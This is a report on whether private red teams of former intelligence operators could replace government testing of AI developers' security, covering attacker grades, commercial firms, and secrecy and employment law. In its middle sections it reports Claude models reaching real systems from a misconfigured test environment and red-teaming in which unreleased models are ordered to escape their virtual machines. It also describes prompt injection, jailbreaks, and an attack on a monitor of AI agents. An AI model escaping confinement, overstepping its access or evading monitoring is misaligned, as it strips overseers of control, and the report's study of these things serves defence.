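# Private red teams of former intelligence operators as a substitute for government security testing

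## What a private red team is and what it would replace

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as "a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" (quoted in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks*, 2025). The team attacks an organisation with its permission to show how a real attacker could succeed and whether the defenders, called the blue team, would notice. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the practice entered computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, pioneered teams to assess the security of classified systems. Commercial firms now sell the same service. A private red team works for such a firm, and clients hire it by contract. Some firms staff their teams largely with people who used to work for the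 NSA, its British counterpart GCHQ or a military cyber unit.

AI developers have a particular reason to want such people, because a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, cost a great deal to produce and very little to use once copied. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a security researcher, put the training cost of GPT-4 at $78 million and pointed out that a thief who runs a stolen model on his own machines escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's guardrails. Foreign intelligence services are among the plausible thieves. One way to prepare for them is government testing, in which an intelligence agency or military cyber unit carries out a practice attack. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes this for American developers, mainly to guard against tampering with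 models, but the practice break-in would be much the same for theft. A developer that hired former operators would hope to get a comparable test without giving a government agency access to its systems.

### Four kinds of test on one developer

Suppose a developer keeps its weights on servers in a data centre that it rents from another company. If it ordered a penetration test, it would give the testers a list of systems, such as the interface through which customers query the model and the login gateway to the servers, and ask them to find as many exploitable flaws as they can in a fixed time. The security staff usually know the dates. If the easiest way to the weights is through a contractor who maintains the building, the testers will miss it because they were asked to test only the listed systems.

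The red team's goal is to steal the weights. It may go through an engineer's laptop, an account at the landlord company or a forgotten backup. Because it needs only one working route, it will leave many flaws unfound. But it also tests the defenders (the blue team), most of whom do not know that an exercise is under way. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) mentions that the attackers accept some limits to prevent lasting damage and that a blue team is optional. Without one, the exercise can show that a route exists but very little about whether anyone would have noticed the attack.

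Adversary emulation is red teaming that copies the known methods of a particular attacker. In Nevo's account of the SolarWinds intrusion, which began in 2019, a group that investigators link to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in a software supplier's updates. The updates were installed by 18,000 organisations, and the group picked more than 200 of them for further intrusion. The malware waited about two weeks before contacting its operators, who controlled each intrusion by hand. A team emulating this group would start from an update that the developer trusts, wait, and work slowly. The method is limited because a team can copy only what somebody has detected. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), reports that, according to many national security experts, the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had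 never become public.

Auditors check a developer's inventories, permissions and staff practice against a set of requirements, such as RAND's rule that weights stay on servers and never on laptops, but they don't attack anything. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends that audits examine what a company has built as well as its documents, and warns that companies tend to improve whatever the auditors measure. (Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells both audits and red-team exercises to AI developers, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge the firm's market.) A developer can pass an audit with every required control in place and still have its weights stolen by someone who combines three small oversights. A red team might find that combination, but its report would not show that the other controls work.

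### The course of an engagement

An engagement begins with scoping, when the client and the firm agree on what counts as success, which attacker the team will imitate, how many people will work for how long, and what information and access the team will start with. These choices determine much of the result. If four people fail to reach the weights in three weeks, that doesn't show that a larger team with more time would also fail.

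The next step is to agree the rules of engagement, the written terms covering what the team may attack, how, when and with whose consent. In the example, the data centre's owner has to be a party to them because it owns the building and much of the equipment, and other tenants may share the network. The terms would normally also name the few employees who know about the exercise and someone who can halt it. Gekker and colleagues think a serious test needs permission for aggressive methods: running malicious code, deceiving employees, planting malware, testing the physical security of buildings, and real or simulated human intelligence (recruiting or manipulating insiders). They complain that organisations often restrict permissions and under-resource the team. Each restriction may be sensible on its own, but it rules out a method that a real attacker could still use.

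Then the team tries to get in. Nevo's outline of an ordinary theft starts with a message to an employee, or a website the employee visits, that causes the attacker's code to run on the employee's computer. A client can also skip this stage by granting the access itself, which practitioners call assumed breach. From the first computer the team moves to others, collecting permissions and trying to stay unseen, until it reaches the servers that hold the weights. Security people call this lateral movement. In a rented data centre, the team may cross from the developer's network into the landlord's and back, and each company's defenders may see only part of this movement.

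A real thief would now copy the weights and send them out. A red team has good reason not to, because RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways weights get stolen, and the team's copy would be one of those. The team can instead prove that it could read the files and then send out a worthless file. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which RAND thinks makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent, so a dummy file of a few kilobytes would not test the alarm for large transfers, which may be the one the developer relies on most.

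In its report, the team describes its route step by step and notes which steps the defenders saw. Gekker and colleagues want the specification to also cover weaknesses that the team noticed but could not exploit in the time it had, and to attach deadlines to the findings, for example two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones. Some findings require a redesign rather than a patch. Finally, the team returns and tries again, because until then the developer has only its own word that the route is closed.

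### RAND's grades of attacker

Scoping a test requires a common vocabulary for describing the attacker the team will imitate, and most writing on AI security takes that vocabulary from RAND. RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, sorts attacks into five grades of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3, for example, should withstand OC3 attacks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both scales and extends them from model weights to research know-how.

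| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 person, several days | up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals seizing an opportunity | 1 person, several weeks | up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | 10 people, several months | up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state institutions, standard operations | 100 people, a year | up to $10 million | SL4 |
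| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years | up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The figures are rough upper limits along a continuum, and RAND warns against treating the grades as distinct types of attacker. OC3 includes insiders, although they have far less money and skill than a syndicate, because they already have access and defending against them costs about as much.

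Headcount and money are also the smaller part of what separates the top two grades from the rest. The definition of OC4 includes vast existing infrastructure, skills in human intelligence and physical operations, and state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. OC5 adds expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and access that a state has built up over decades. The OC4 budget comes to $100,000 per person for the year, which would barely pay a skilled operator's salary, let alone build the tools. It is enough only because the state has already paid for the tools, and RAND notes that a state's marginal cost per attack is generally much lower than the full cost of developing the capability. A firm would therefore not become an OC4 attacker just by putting a hundred people and $10 million into one engagement.

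RAND's confidence also falls as the grades rise. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading institutions, and the top states can each mount more than 100 of these a year. For SL5, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most top-priority operations. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Nevo recalled that some thought standard industry practice was enough against any state, while others thought nothing physically possible would stop one. He thinks known breaches refute the first view and the second is somewhat overstated, since states have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

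### Two comparisons

Whether a private red team is good enough can depend on whether it is compared with a real state attacker or with the government testers it would replace. The answers can differ widely, because those testers are not an OC5 operation either. An agency seems unlikely to commit a thousand people for years to a domestic company's exercise. It would also have reason to withhold its best tools. If it used a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker, the company's defenders might spot it and get it fixed, and the agency could no longer use it abroad.

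The precedent that Banerjee and Aarne cite for government testing supports this. In Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise, an NSA red team simulated coordinated attacks on American military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. It found the defences inadequate, and its findings helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. A private firm could have used the same tools. But this was a single exercise, almost thirty years ago, against weak defences. A developer close to SL4 might well withstand attacks with public tools, and a government team's advantage would then be the kind of non-public tools that the NSA left out in 1997, if it chose to use them.

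Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. That claim compares private teams with the attackers they imitate, and it may be correct without settling whether an agency's exercise would do better. Whether a private team can substitute for government testing depends on how it compares with the government's testers. The comparison with attackers still matters to the developer, since a private team could match the government's testers in every respect and both could miss the route that a foreign service later takes.

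Government testers may also know more about what foreign services are doing now, and could choose their methods to match. But an agency can share that knowledge without running the test attacks itself. Banerjee and Aarne themselves recommend, separately from the exercises, a centre through which agencies would give developers profiles of attackers and warnings of zero-days.

### The argument for substitution

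Banerjee and Aarne's plan hints at several reasons a developer might want to avoid government testing. They would begin with one or two volunteers, partly to build trust, which suggests that they do not take that trust for granted. The results would be classified, so a developer might not be able to discuss its own weaknesses freely with its engineers, insurers or landlord. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for developers that have large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure, and a company may hesitate to volunteer for a pilot that could become an obligation. One can also infer from the work intelligence agencies do that an agency that finds a way to the weights might keep that knowledge for later use. RAND observes that developers will have a significantly harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating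 against targets on their own soil.

The case for hiring a private team in the agency's place then rests on five premises:

1. Former operators retain the skill that made them useful to the state.
2. The firm or its client can replace or simulate what they no longer have, such as secret tools, interception and long-prepared access.
3. They can carry out the attack lawfully as private persons.
4. Developers can trust them more than they can trust an agency.
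5. The firm and its client can manage the risks that the team brings with it.

The first two premises are about capability, and how much the private team needs depends on what it is compared with. To equal the government's testers, it needs substitutes only for what those testers would really have used. To stand in for an OC5 attacker, it needs substitutes for nearly everything in the last row of RAND's table. The third premise, that the data centre's owner consents, must hold completely, because a team without that consent is an intruder.

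The fourth premise explains why a developer would choose a private firm over an agency. If developers have no better grounds for trusting a firm of former NSA staff than for trusting the NSA, they gain little by the exchange, however skilled the firm is. The fourth premise also depends on the fifth, because a private firm brings risks of its own. Its files may describe how to reach several competing developers' weights, which makes it a target for theft. It may also employ people whom intrusion vendors, firms that sell hacking services for use against targets that have not consented, would be glad to hire. Agencies have leaks and disloyal staff too, so the fifth premise requires only that the added risk stay smaller than the one the developer was trying to avoid by keeping the agency out.

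## What AI developers buy today and what rules ask of them

AI developers already pay outsiders to attack them, and firms sell much of this work as "AI red teaming". The phrase covers both trying to make a model misbehave and trying to break into the company that built it. Only the second service could replace a test in which an intelligence agency tries to steal the model's weights.

### Two meanings of AI red teaming

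An attack on a model consists mostly of prompts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI system that automates such attacks. GPT-Red sends a prompt to a target model, reads the response, discards what failed and builds on what worked. It looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads that make it act against its user's wishes. Outside testers do related work by hand. In its account of the safeguards on its more capable models, Anthropic reports that external partners tested its defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that extract help the model should refuse.

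*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded paper from the British defence institute RUSI, counts such red teaming as one form of third-party model evaluation. It grades evaluators by how much access they have. A black-box evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs, while a white-box evaluator is given the weights, architecture and training data, which are what an infrastructure red team is trying to reach.

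"Red-teaming" can mean testing AI models for misuse or trying to break into an organisation, and the shared name makes the two easy to confuse. Anthropic marked its goal of "World-class internal red-teaming" completed in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the goal concerned misuse of its models and was to build on existing work that included a bounty for jailbreaks. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI would hire red-teaming organisations "to test systems" as part of a plan to keep criminals from exploiting its models.

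Some exercises fall between the two. If a tester hides an instruction in a document, and a developer's internal AI agent reads it and sends out a password, then tricking the model has breached the company's security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also uses "red-teaming" to mean ordering unreleased models to try to escape the virtual machines that confine them. One way to classify an advertised exercise is by whether the attacker would end up with a forbidden answer or with access to the company's systems.

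The distinction also narrows the case against government testers, because a developer can welcome officials who probe its models and still not want an intelligence agency inside its network. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* thanks two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, for rigorous testing of its safeguards.

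### SpecterOps and OpenAI

In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI announced that it had partnered with SpecterOps, an American security company, for continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production environments. That range is wide enough to include both an engineer's laptop and the servers that run the models. OpenAI published no findings or fixes, and it did not state which attacker SpecterOps would imitate, what access SpecterOps would start with or whether it could deceive employees.

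SpecterOps says it looks for attack routes that chain together permissions which each look reasonable alone. It gives two examples in its April 2026 notice on joining an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders access to restricted cyber models (SpecterOps, 2026). In one, a compromised developer account has permissions on GitHub, where programmers keep code, that expose the secret keys used by the system that builds the software. In the other, a helpdesk role might give access to the company's login service. The firm stresses what happens after an attacker has a foothold, which suits an assumed-breach test. It also says it has frontline experience at OpenAI, among other organisations, but does not tie either example to OpenAI. In June, SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) still referred readers to OpenAI's March 2025 announcement for information on the partnership.

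According to OpenAI's announcement, SpecterOps is also helping to produce skills training for OpenAI's models, and the firm uses those models through the April programme. A firm with several reasons to keep a client has more to lose from an unwelcome report than one hired for a single job, though these dealings don't show that SpecterOps's tests are lenient.

There is little evidence that SpecterOps employs former intelligence staff. In a sponsor profile published by the conference organiser IQPC, the firm describes its professional backgrounds as "rooted in the U.S. intelligence community" and names Raphael Mudge, David McGuire and Jason Frank as founders. SpecterOps (2017) introduced Mudge as the creator of Cobalt Strike, a software platform for imitating intruders, which is evidence of skill but not of government service. The job site Welcome to the Jungle lists an unnamed SpecterOps leader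 who was once a network exploitation vulnerability analyst for the US Marine Corps. He is probably McGuire, now the chief executive, because his other jobs match the career in The Org's *David McGuire*. These sources identify one executive with a probable military cyber background, but they do not show who carried out the attacks on OpenAI or how many of those people came from an agency.

### Calif and Irregular

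The most telling public result is a customer's recommendation on the home page of Calif, a security firm. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes that Calif "successfully breached security to reach critical assets" and that Anthropic used the lessons to lock down its environment. The recommendation is undated, and "critical assets" could mean weights, customer data or the accounts of senior administrators. Clinton does not mention how long the team took or whether Anthropic gave it a way in. A breach from the public internet would show a much more serious weakness than one that started with an employee's password.

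Calif also displays the logos of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The logos show some commercial relationship, but each company might have bought a break-in, a review of one product or a test for jailbreaks. Andy Nguyen, a security researcher at Google, says his team has used Calif for security assessments, and that Calif found weaknesses and helped harden Google's protections. He does not mention DeepMind's model weights. Meta's logo is absent, and it is unclear whether Meta hires another firm.

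Calif lists the two kinds of red teaming separately. Under AI red teaming, it offers jailbreaks, prompt injection, abuse of the tools a model can use, and data exfiltration (getting data out). Under security assessments, it offers red teaming and reviews of infrastructure and products. A third group of services is for companies that rent out computing for AI. Calif checks whether a previous tenant could have left something behind in a server's firmware, the low-level software that runs before the operating system, and whether one customer can reach another across the shared network. Such a check might matter as much as a test break-in at its own offices to the developer in the earlier example, who rents space in someone else's data centre.

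On its home page, Calif asks customers to judge it by its published research and does not cite government service as a credential. It may employ former operators, but the page doesn't show that they make up much of its staff. The Anthropic break-in is therefore evidence that outside attackers can succeed, but not much evidence of what an intelligence background adds.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is better known for work on models. Hurel and colleagues list it as an independent evaluator focused on cybersecurity evaluation, which in their context means assessing what a model can do. It has also shaped how people discuss infrastructure. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND study behind the OC and SL scales. The study, which Irregular presents on its page *Securing AI Model Weights*, identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and estimates how feasible each is for different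 attackers. That is useful for designing a test, but the page describes no attack on a client and gives no employment history for Irregular's staff.

### What laws and company policies demand

AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks, have begun to gain legal force. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. According to the report, most risk-management initiatives remain voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into law.

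*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules in two of these jurisdictions. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires them to send the EU AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

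The Californian penalty applies to the developer's own written promises. A developer could be fined for skipping an annual break-in by an outside team if it had promised one, but it could hardly violate a promise to "consider" outside testing. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to significant actions in most of them. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure only what companies have written down, and a company may test more than it promises.

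An earlier edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching precautions to the capabilities of its models, called for both a sample-based audit of whether the company's security controls worked and periodic, broadly scoped, independent testing by expert red-teamers. The red-teamers were to be renowned in the industry and recognised in competitive challenges. These criteria fit the winner of a public hacking contest better than a former intelligence operator, whose best work is secret and who may have no public reputation. A developer that wanted to hire former state attackers would need another way to judge their quality.

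Anthropic has since moved away from detailed requirements. Its February 2026 risk report calls the lists of required controls in earlier editions "overly rigid". The report describes the company's security for model weights but doesn't name any outside red team that has tested it.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators of its models much more exact requirements. Claude models had reached real computer systems from a third party's misconfigured test environment. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to isolating tests from the internet by default, trying to escape the test environment before the evaluation begins, writing the permitted targets into every prompt and monitoring the model in real time. These practices protect outsiders from the model, but they don't require anyone to test whether a thief could steal the model.

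### What developers publish, and what an outsider can check

Anthropic states which attackers its defences are meant to stop. Its February report puts most non-state attackers in scope, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, without the protection against insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that the company kept states out of scope in August and added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard.

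A red team that broke in by imitating a foreign service would therefore not contradict anything Anthropic claims, but it could show how large the gap is and which repairs would be cheapest. A break-in with the means of a criminal gang would count directly against Anthropic's claim. Clinton's recommendation of Calif could describe either kind of break-in.

The February report also lists ten security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. A red team could test all of these, for example by sending data out slowly enough to stay below the limit, but the report contains no results from such tests. In February, a footnote marked redacted text on one control, the two-person rule for access to weights. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic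 had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

There is a good reason for this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* explains that the company redacts its plans partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, and that full-time employees, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full version. Nobody should expect a developer to publish a working way to steal its weights. But outsiders would need the caveats most to judge the controls, so the public has to rely on people inside the company to have read them critically.

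A developer can keep the route of an attack secret and still publish some of the results. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* gives figures from an internal sprint in which more than 250 people and the company's AI agents searched for flaws across more than 100 service areas. The teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Testers reproduced 19.5% of findings on running software, and follow-up checks found a gap between the fixes engineers had approved and those in use. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings, so readers can't tell how many were reproduced, and the sprint was a search for flaws by insiders. Still, OpenAI could release similar counts from SpecterOps' attacks, such as how many routes reached a sensitive system and how many the defenders noticed, without helping a thief much.

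ai.rud.is reports that an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The public therefore knows the target, the tester's employer, the duration and roughly the outcome. But the monitoring system is meant to catch misbehaving AI, so the exercise does not show whether a foreign thief would get past the company's other defences.

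Without test results, outsiders argue over the wording of security policies. In the discussion of *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant who calls the policy "our RSP" says a threat the author describes is out of scope. The author disagrees and quotes the policy's list of attackers. A break-in test could show whether the threat was realistic, but not whether the policy covered it.

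Pressure from lawmakers also has limits. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real systems, Congressman Greg Casar wrote to the company. His follow-up letter lists questions that he says Anthropic failed to answer fully, including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk.

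## What former operators keep and what they lose on leaving government

The argument for hiring a private team rests on the premise that former operators keep the skill that made them useful to the state. But an agency's capability includes more than its staff's skill, and much of it stays behind when someone resigns. Suppose an operator leaves the NSA after eight years of breaking into foreign networks and joins a firm that attacks AI developers under contract.

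| What she had at the agency | Does it leave with her? |
|---|---|
| Individual skill | Yes, though it ages |
| Planning habits | Yes, if the contract gives her time to use them |
| Team organisation | Partly: she knows how the team worked, but her colleagues stay |
| Tools | No, though she can write new ones |
| Secret flaws | No: she may remember them but may not disclose them |
| Collection systems, such as interception | No |
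| Legal authority | No |

A former operator's skill includes guessing from a few error messages how an administrator has set up a system, and knowing which actions tend to set off an alarm. Her planning habits might include studying a target for weeks before touching it and preparing a second way in before she needs one.

Team organisation is harder to classify as kept or lost. Even the NSA red team in Eligible Receiver 97, which used off-the-shelf equipment, had specialised roles. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, names Captain Michael Sare as its head and Keith Abernethy as its chief targeting officer. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo argues that a serious red team needs people who can handle physical entry and human intelligence as well as computers. One former operator knows how such a team divides its work but can't do all of it herself. A firm that hired six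 people from the same unit might recreate much of that division of work.

The tools belong to the government, and an employee who took copies would commit theft as well as a secrecy offence. The agency also keeps its stock of secret flaws and its means of getting more. Nevo points out that China requires researchers and companies with any presence there to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hacking organisations. A private firm can look for flaws or buy them, but it can't order anyone to report them.

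Knowledge of interception can be of little use without equipment. Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System*, a repost of a Wired report, mentions Quantum insert, a code-injection technique that the NSA and GCHQ used to hack the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom. A former operator might remember how it works but be unable to carry it out, because it depends on equipment placed where the target's traffic passes. She also loses her legal authority when she leaves the job, so hacking that was once part of her duties becomes a crime unless the target's owner has agreed to it.

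### Joyce's account of how the NSA breaks in

How much these losses matter depends on how often an agency needs what a former operator has lost. The best public testimony is Rob Joyce's talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), which he gave at the USENIX Enigma security conference while he headed Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit. The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) lists the six stages he described: reconnaissance, the first break-in, making the access last, installing tools, moving through the network, and collecting and removing data.

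Joyce thought people overrated zero-days. On big corporate networks, he said, "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero day", and other routes are easier and less risky. His examples were published flaws that nobody has patched, administrators' passwords left in scripts, and heating controllers connected to the main network. He also claimed that the NSA often knows a network better than the people who designed and run it. Packet Storm quotes him as saying that those people know the technologies they meant to use, while the NSA knows the ones actually in use.

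If he was right, the operator keeps most of what she needs to test a large corporate network. But patience depends partly on budget. Joyce warned against opening a network for a weekend so that a supplier can repair something remotely, because state attackers wait for such openings. An agency can wait a year for one, while a red team on a three-week contract will catch it only if the repair happens during those weeks.

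The more an agency relies on ordinary methods, the less a former operator loses by leaving, but also the less she knows that a good tester could not have learned outside government. This is awkward for firms that advertise an agency background. The security writer Bruce Schneier found "nothing really surprising" in Joyce's talk, and in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* he asked why the NSA had put Joyce on stage.

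Joyce had reasons to play down his unit's secret methods, and he didn't mention Quantum insert. Outsiders cannot check his claim that the NSA holds very few zero-days. Nevo calls zero-days the bread and butter of attacks. The two may disagree less than it seems, since Joyce was talking mostly about getting into a network, while Nevo counts any unpublished flaw that an attacker uses at any stage, including to reach encrypted weights or avoid detection. The later stages matter most for an AI developer. Joyce's remark about big corporate networks gives little reason to think that persistence alone would get an attacker into a well-isolated store of weights.

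### Duties that outlast the job

U.S. government employees and contractors must sign Standard Form 312, the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, before they see classified information. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* says the signer agrees "never to disclose classified information to an unauthorized person", and this obligation continues after resignation. The form covers unmarked information and oral communications, so an operator isn't free to discuss a technique just because she learned it in conversation.

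Whether the client's security chief holds a clearance makes little difference. According to ISOO, access requires a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know the information for official duties. The chief would probably fail the last condition, since protecting a private company's weights is not normally an official duty.

Two criminal statutes reprinted in the booklet each carry up to ten years in prison. Section 793 of Title 18 covers, among other things, wilfully passing on national defence information that the holder has reason to believe could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Section 798, which fits NSA work more closely, punishes disclosing classified information about codes and communications intelligence or using it to the country's detriment.

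Many former staff must also submit their writing to their old agency before release, a process called pre-publication review, which can delay conference talks as well as memoirs. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a broader agreement. It covers any writing derived from that intelligence that they plan to show to someone without access, so a red team's confidential report to a client could need review even though nobody intends to publish it.

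It is unclear how much harm such review prevents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal year 2026 directed four intelligence officials, including the heads of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency but not the director of the NSA, to describe the five most harmful items that review had caught in five years.

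In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for current or former members of the security and intelligence services to disclose, without authority, information about security or intelligence that they obtained through their work. Prosecutors need not prove that the disclosure caused damage. The maximum sentence is two years, much lower than under the American statutes, but the British offence is broader in that it also covers unclassified information. A former GCHQ operator therefore needs official permission to explain an old technique to a client.

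### A weakness the tester cannot explain

These duties become difficult when the operator recognises equipment from her classified work. Suppose she is testing the developer that rents space in a data centre, and she finds a cooling controller on the network. She knows the model because her old unit had a classified way of getting from it into nearby servers. As far as she knows, nobody has published that method. The rules of engagement allow the team to attack the controller.

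A former operator who knows a classified technique for attacking a device may still test that device in any way that a competent tester with no government past would. She can check whether the client's network can reach it, whether it still has the maker's default password and whether it lacks published patches. If one of those routes works, she can describe it in full. But she should not rebuild the classified technique from memory, even if she tells nobody, because the client's logs could record it and the defenders might work out how it functions.

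If the ordinary checks find nothing, she can't write that the controller is "known to be exploitable". Hinting is hardly safer, because if she asks a colleague to spend another day on the controller and refuses to say why, he can infer that there is something to find and may guess where she learned it.

She still has lawful ways to help. The firm can advise the developer to put building controllers on a separate network, if it would give any client the same advice. Joyce publicly recommended splitting up networks and warned about heating controllers, so this advice reveals no secrets. She can also ask her former agency for guidance. According to The Register, Joyce said that an outside committee evaluates newly discovered flaws to decide when their makers should be told, and the exposure of an American AI developer would be a reason to tell this maker. However, the answer may be no, or may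 not come before the engagement ends.

A firm can avoid some of the problem by writing down its method before the test. A former operator reveals nothing by closely examining a particular controller if the checklist requires her to do so for every controller. If she adds that examination during the test, even she may not know whether she is drawing on general experience or a secret, and her nondisclosure agreement offers no simple way to tell.

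Leaked information remains classified. Any tester can design an exercise from the newspaper accounts of Quantum insert published since 2013, but a former operator who told a client that those accounts were accurate would be confirming classified information.

A report with no findings ordinarily means that the testers found no way into the client's systems in the time they had. From a team of former operators, it could also mean that one of them knows of a possible way in but is not allowed to disclose it.

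### Working for foreign governments

American law also restricts where former intelligence staff may work, mainly when the employer is a foreign government. Under 50 U.S.C. § 3073a, they may not work for any foreign government on national security, intelligence, military or internal security matters for 30 months after leaving a covered position. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. The head of each agency decides which positions are covered, based on their access to sensitive sources and methods, and contractors and assigned military personnel can hold them too. People who have left covered positions must report relevant foreign work when they accept it and every year afterwards, with no stated end date. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison.

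The head of the agency can waive the ban for up to five years at a time. Under *ICD 712*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), an applicant for a waiver has to name the employer and the foreign body that would receive the work. *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*, in Intelligence Community News, reports that the office said it was worried foreign governments would gain the "experience and expertise" of former American staff, as the United Arab Emirates did in the hacking operation Project Raven. This gives some official support to the first premise, since the government would be unlikely to restrict people who took nothing valuable with them when they left. But it doesn't show how much of their value is skill and how much is knowledge of secrets.

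Section 3073a does not stop an operator from testing a privately owned American developer the week after she resigns. Its ban does also cover companies that a foreign government controls or finances "in whole or in major part", so a firm might have to keep recent leavers off work for a state-backed AI company in the Gulf. A small stake held by a sovereign wealth fund would probably not trigger the ban. A former operator who is unsure can ask her old agency for a written opinion.

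The 30-month ban applies only to people who held covered positions on or after 15 March 2022. Before that, former staff only had to report such jobs, and only for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Government Employment by Armed Services Retirees*. A founder who left the NSA in 2015 was therefore never subject to the ban. Military personnel are also covered by a separate provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, and those who violate it can lose their clearance and their Defense Department pay and benefits.

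Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime for anyone, not just former officials, to assist a foreign intelligence service with activities in the United Kingdom or with activities abroad that harm the country's safety or interests. It sets no waiting period for people who leave GCHQ.

### How fast the skill ages

Joyce's talk is more than ten years old, but its list of weaknesses still applies. The exposed keys and accounts with excessive permissions that SpecterOps cited in 2026 closely resemble the passwords and administrator logins he described, so an operator who learned in 2012 to look for careless permissions would still find them. Individual flaws can also last surprisingly long. Joyce recalled NSA testers who returned to a network after two years and found that the flaws they had reported were still there.

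A former operator's knowledge of particular systems goes out of date sooner than her general habits do. AI developers keep their model weights in clusters of specialised chips that barely existed when many of today's senior security executives left government. Nevo says that the firmware of these chips usually goes unaudited and that the software for training models depends on many other software packages. Someone who attacked office networks for eight years has good general habits for working on these clusters but may have no experience with them. Defences also change, so a technique that avoided detection in 2012 may set off an alarm now.

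No one seems to have published a measurement of how quickly intrusion skill decays. The statute includes no reason for setting the ban at 30 months, so that number can't be taken as an official estimate. A client would do better to ask when a former operator last carried out an intrusion than when he or she left the agency. Managers can have stopped doing intrusions long before they leave. According to Joyce's conference biography, he started as an engineer and then held leadership posts on both the defensive and the intelligence-gathering sides of the NSA. The biography lists no period as a hands-on operator.

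### What "former NSA" proves

The NSA employs linguists, mathematicians, lawyers and accountants, and many of its technical staff build or protect systems rather than break into them. TAO, its hacking unit, was one of many units. "Former military intelligence" is an even vaguer description than "former NSA". The Congressional Research Service reports that about 80% of the American intelligence workforce belongs to parts of the Defense Department, and that such service is common among military retirees.

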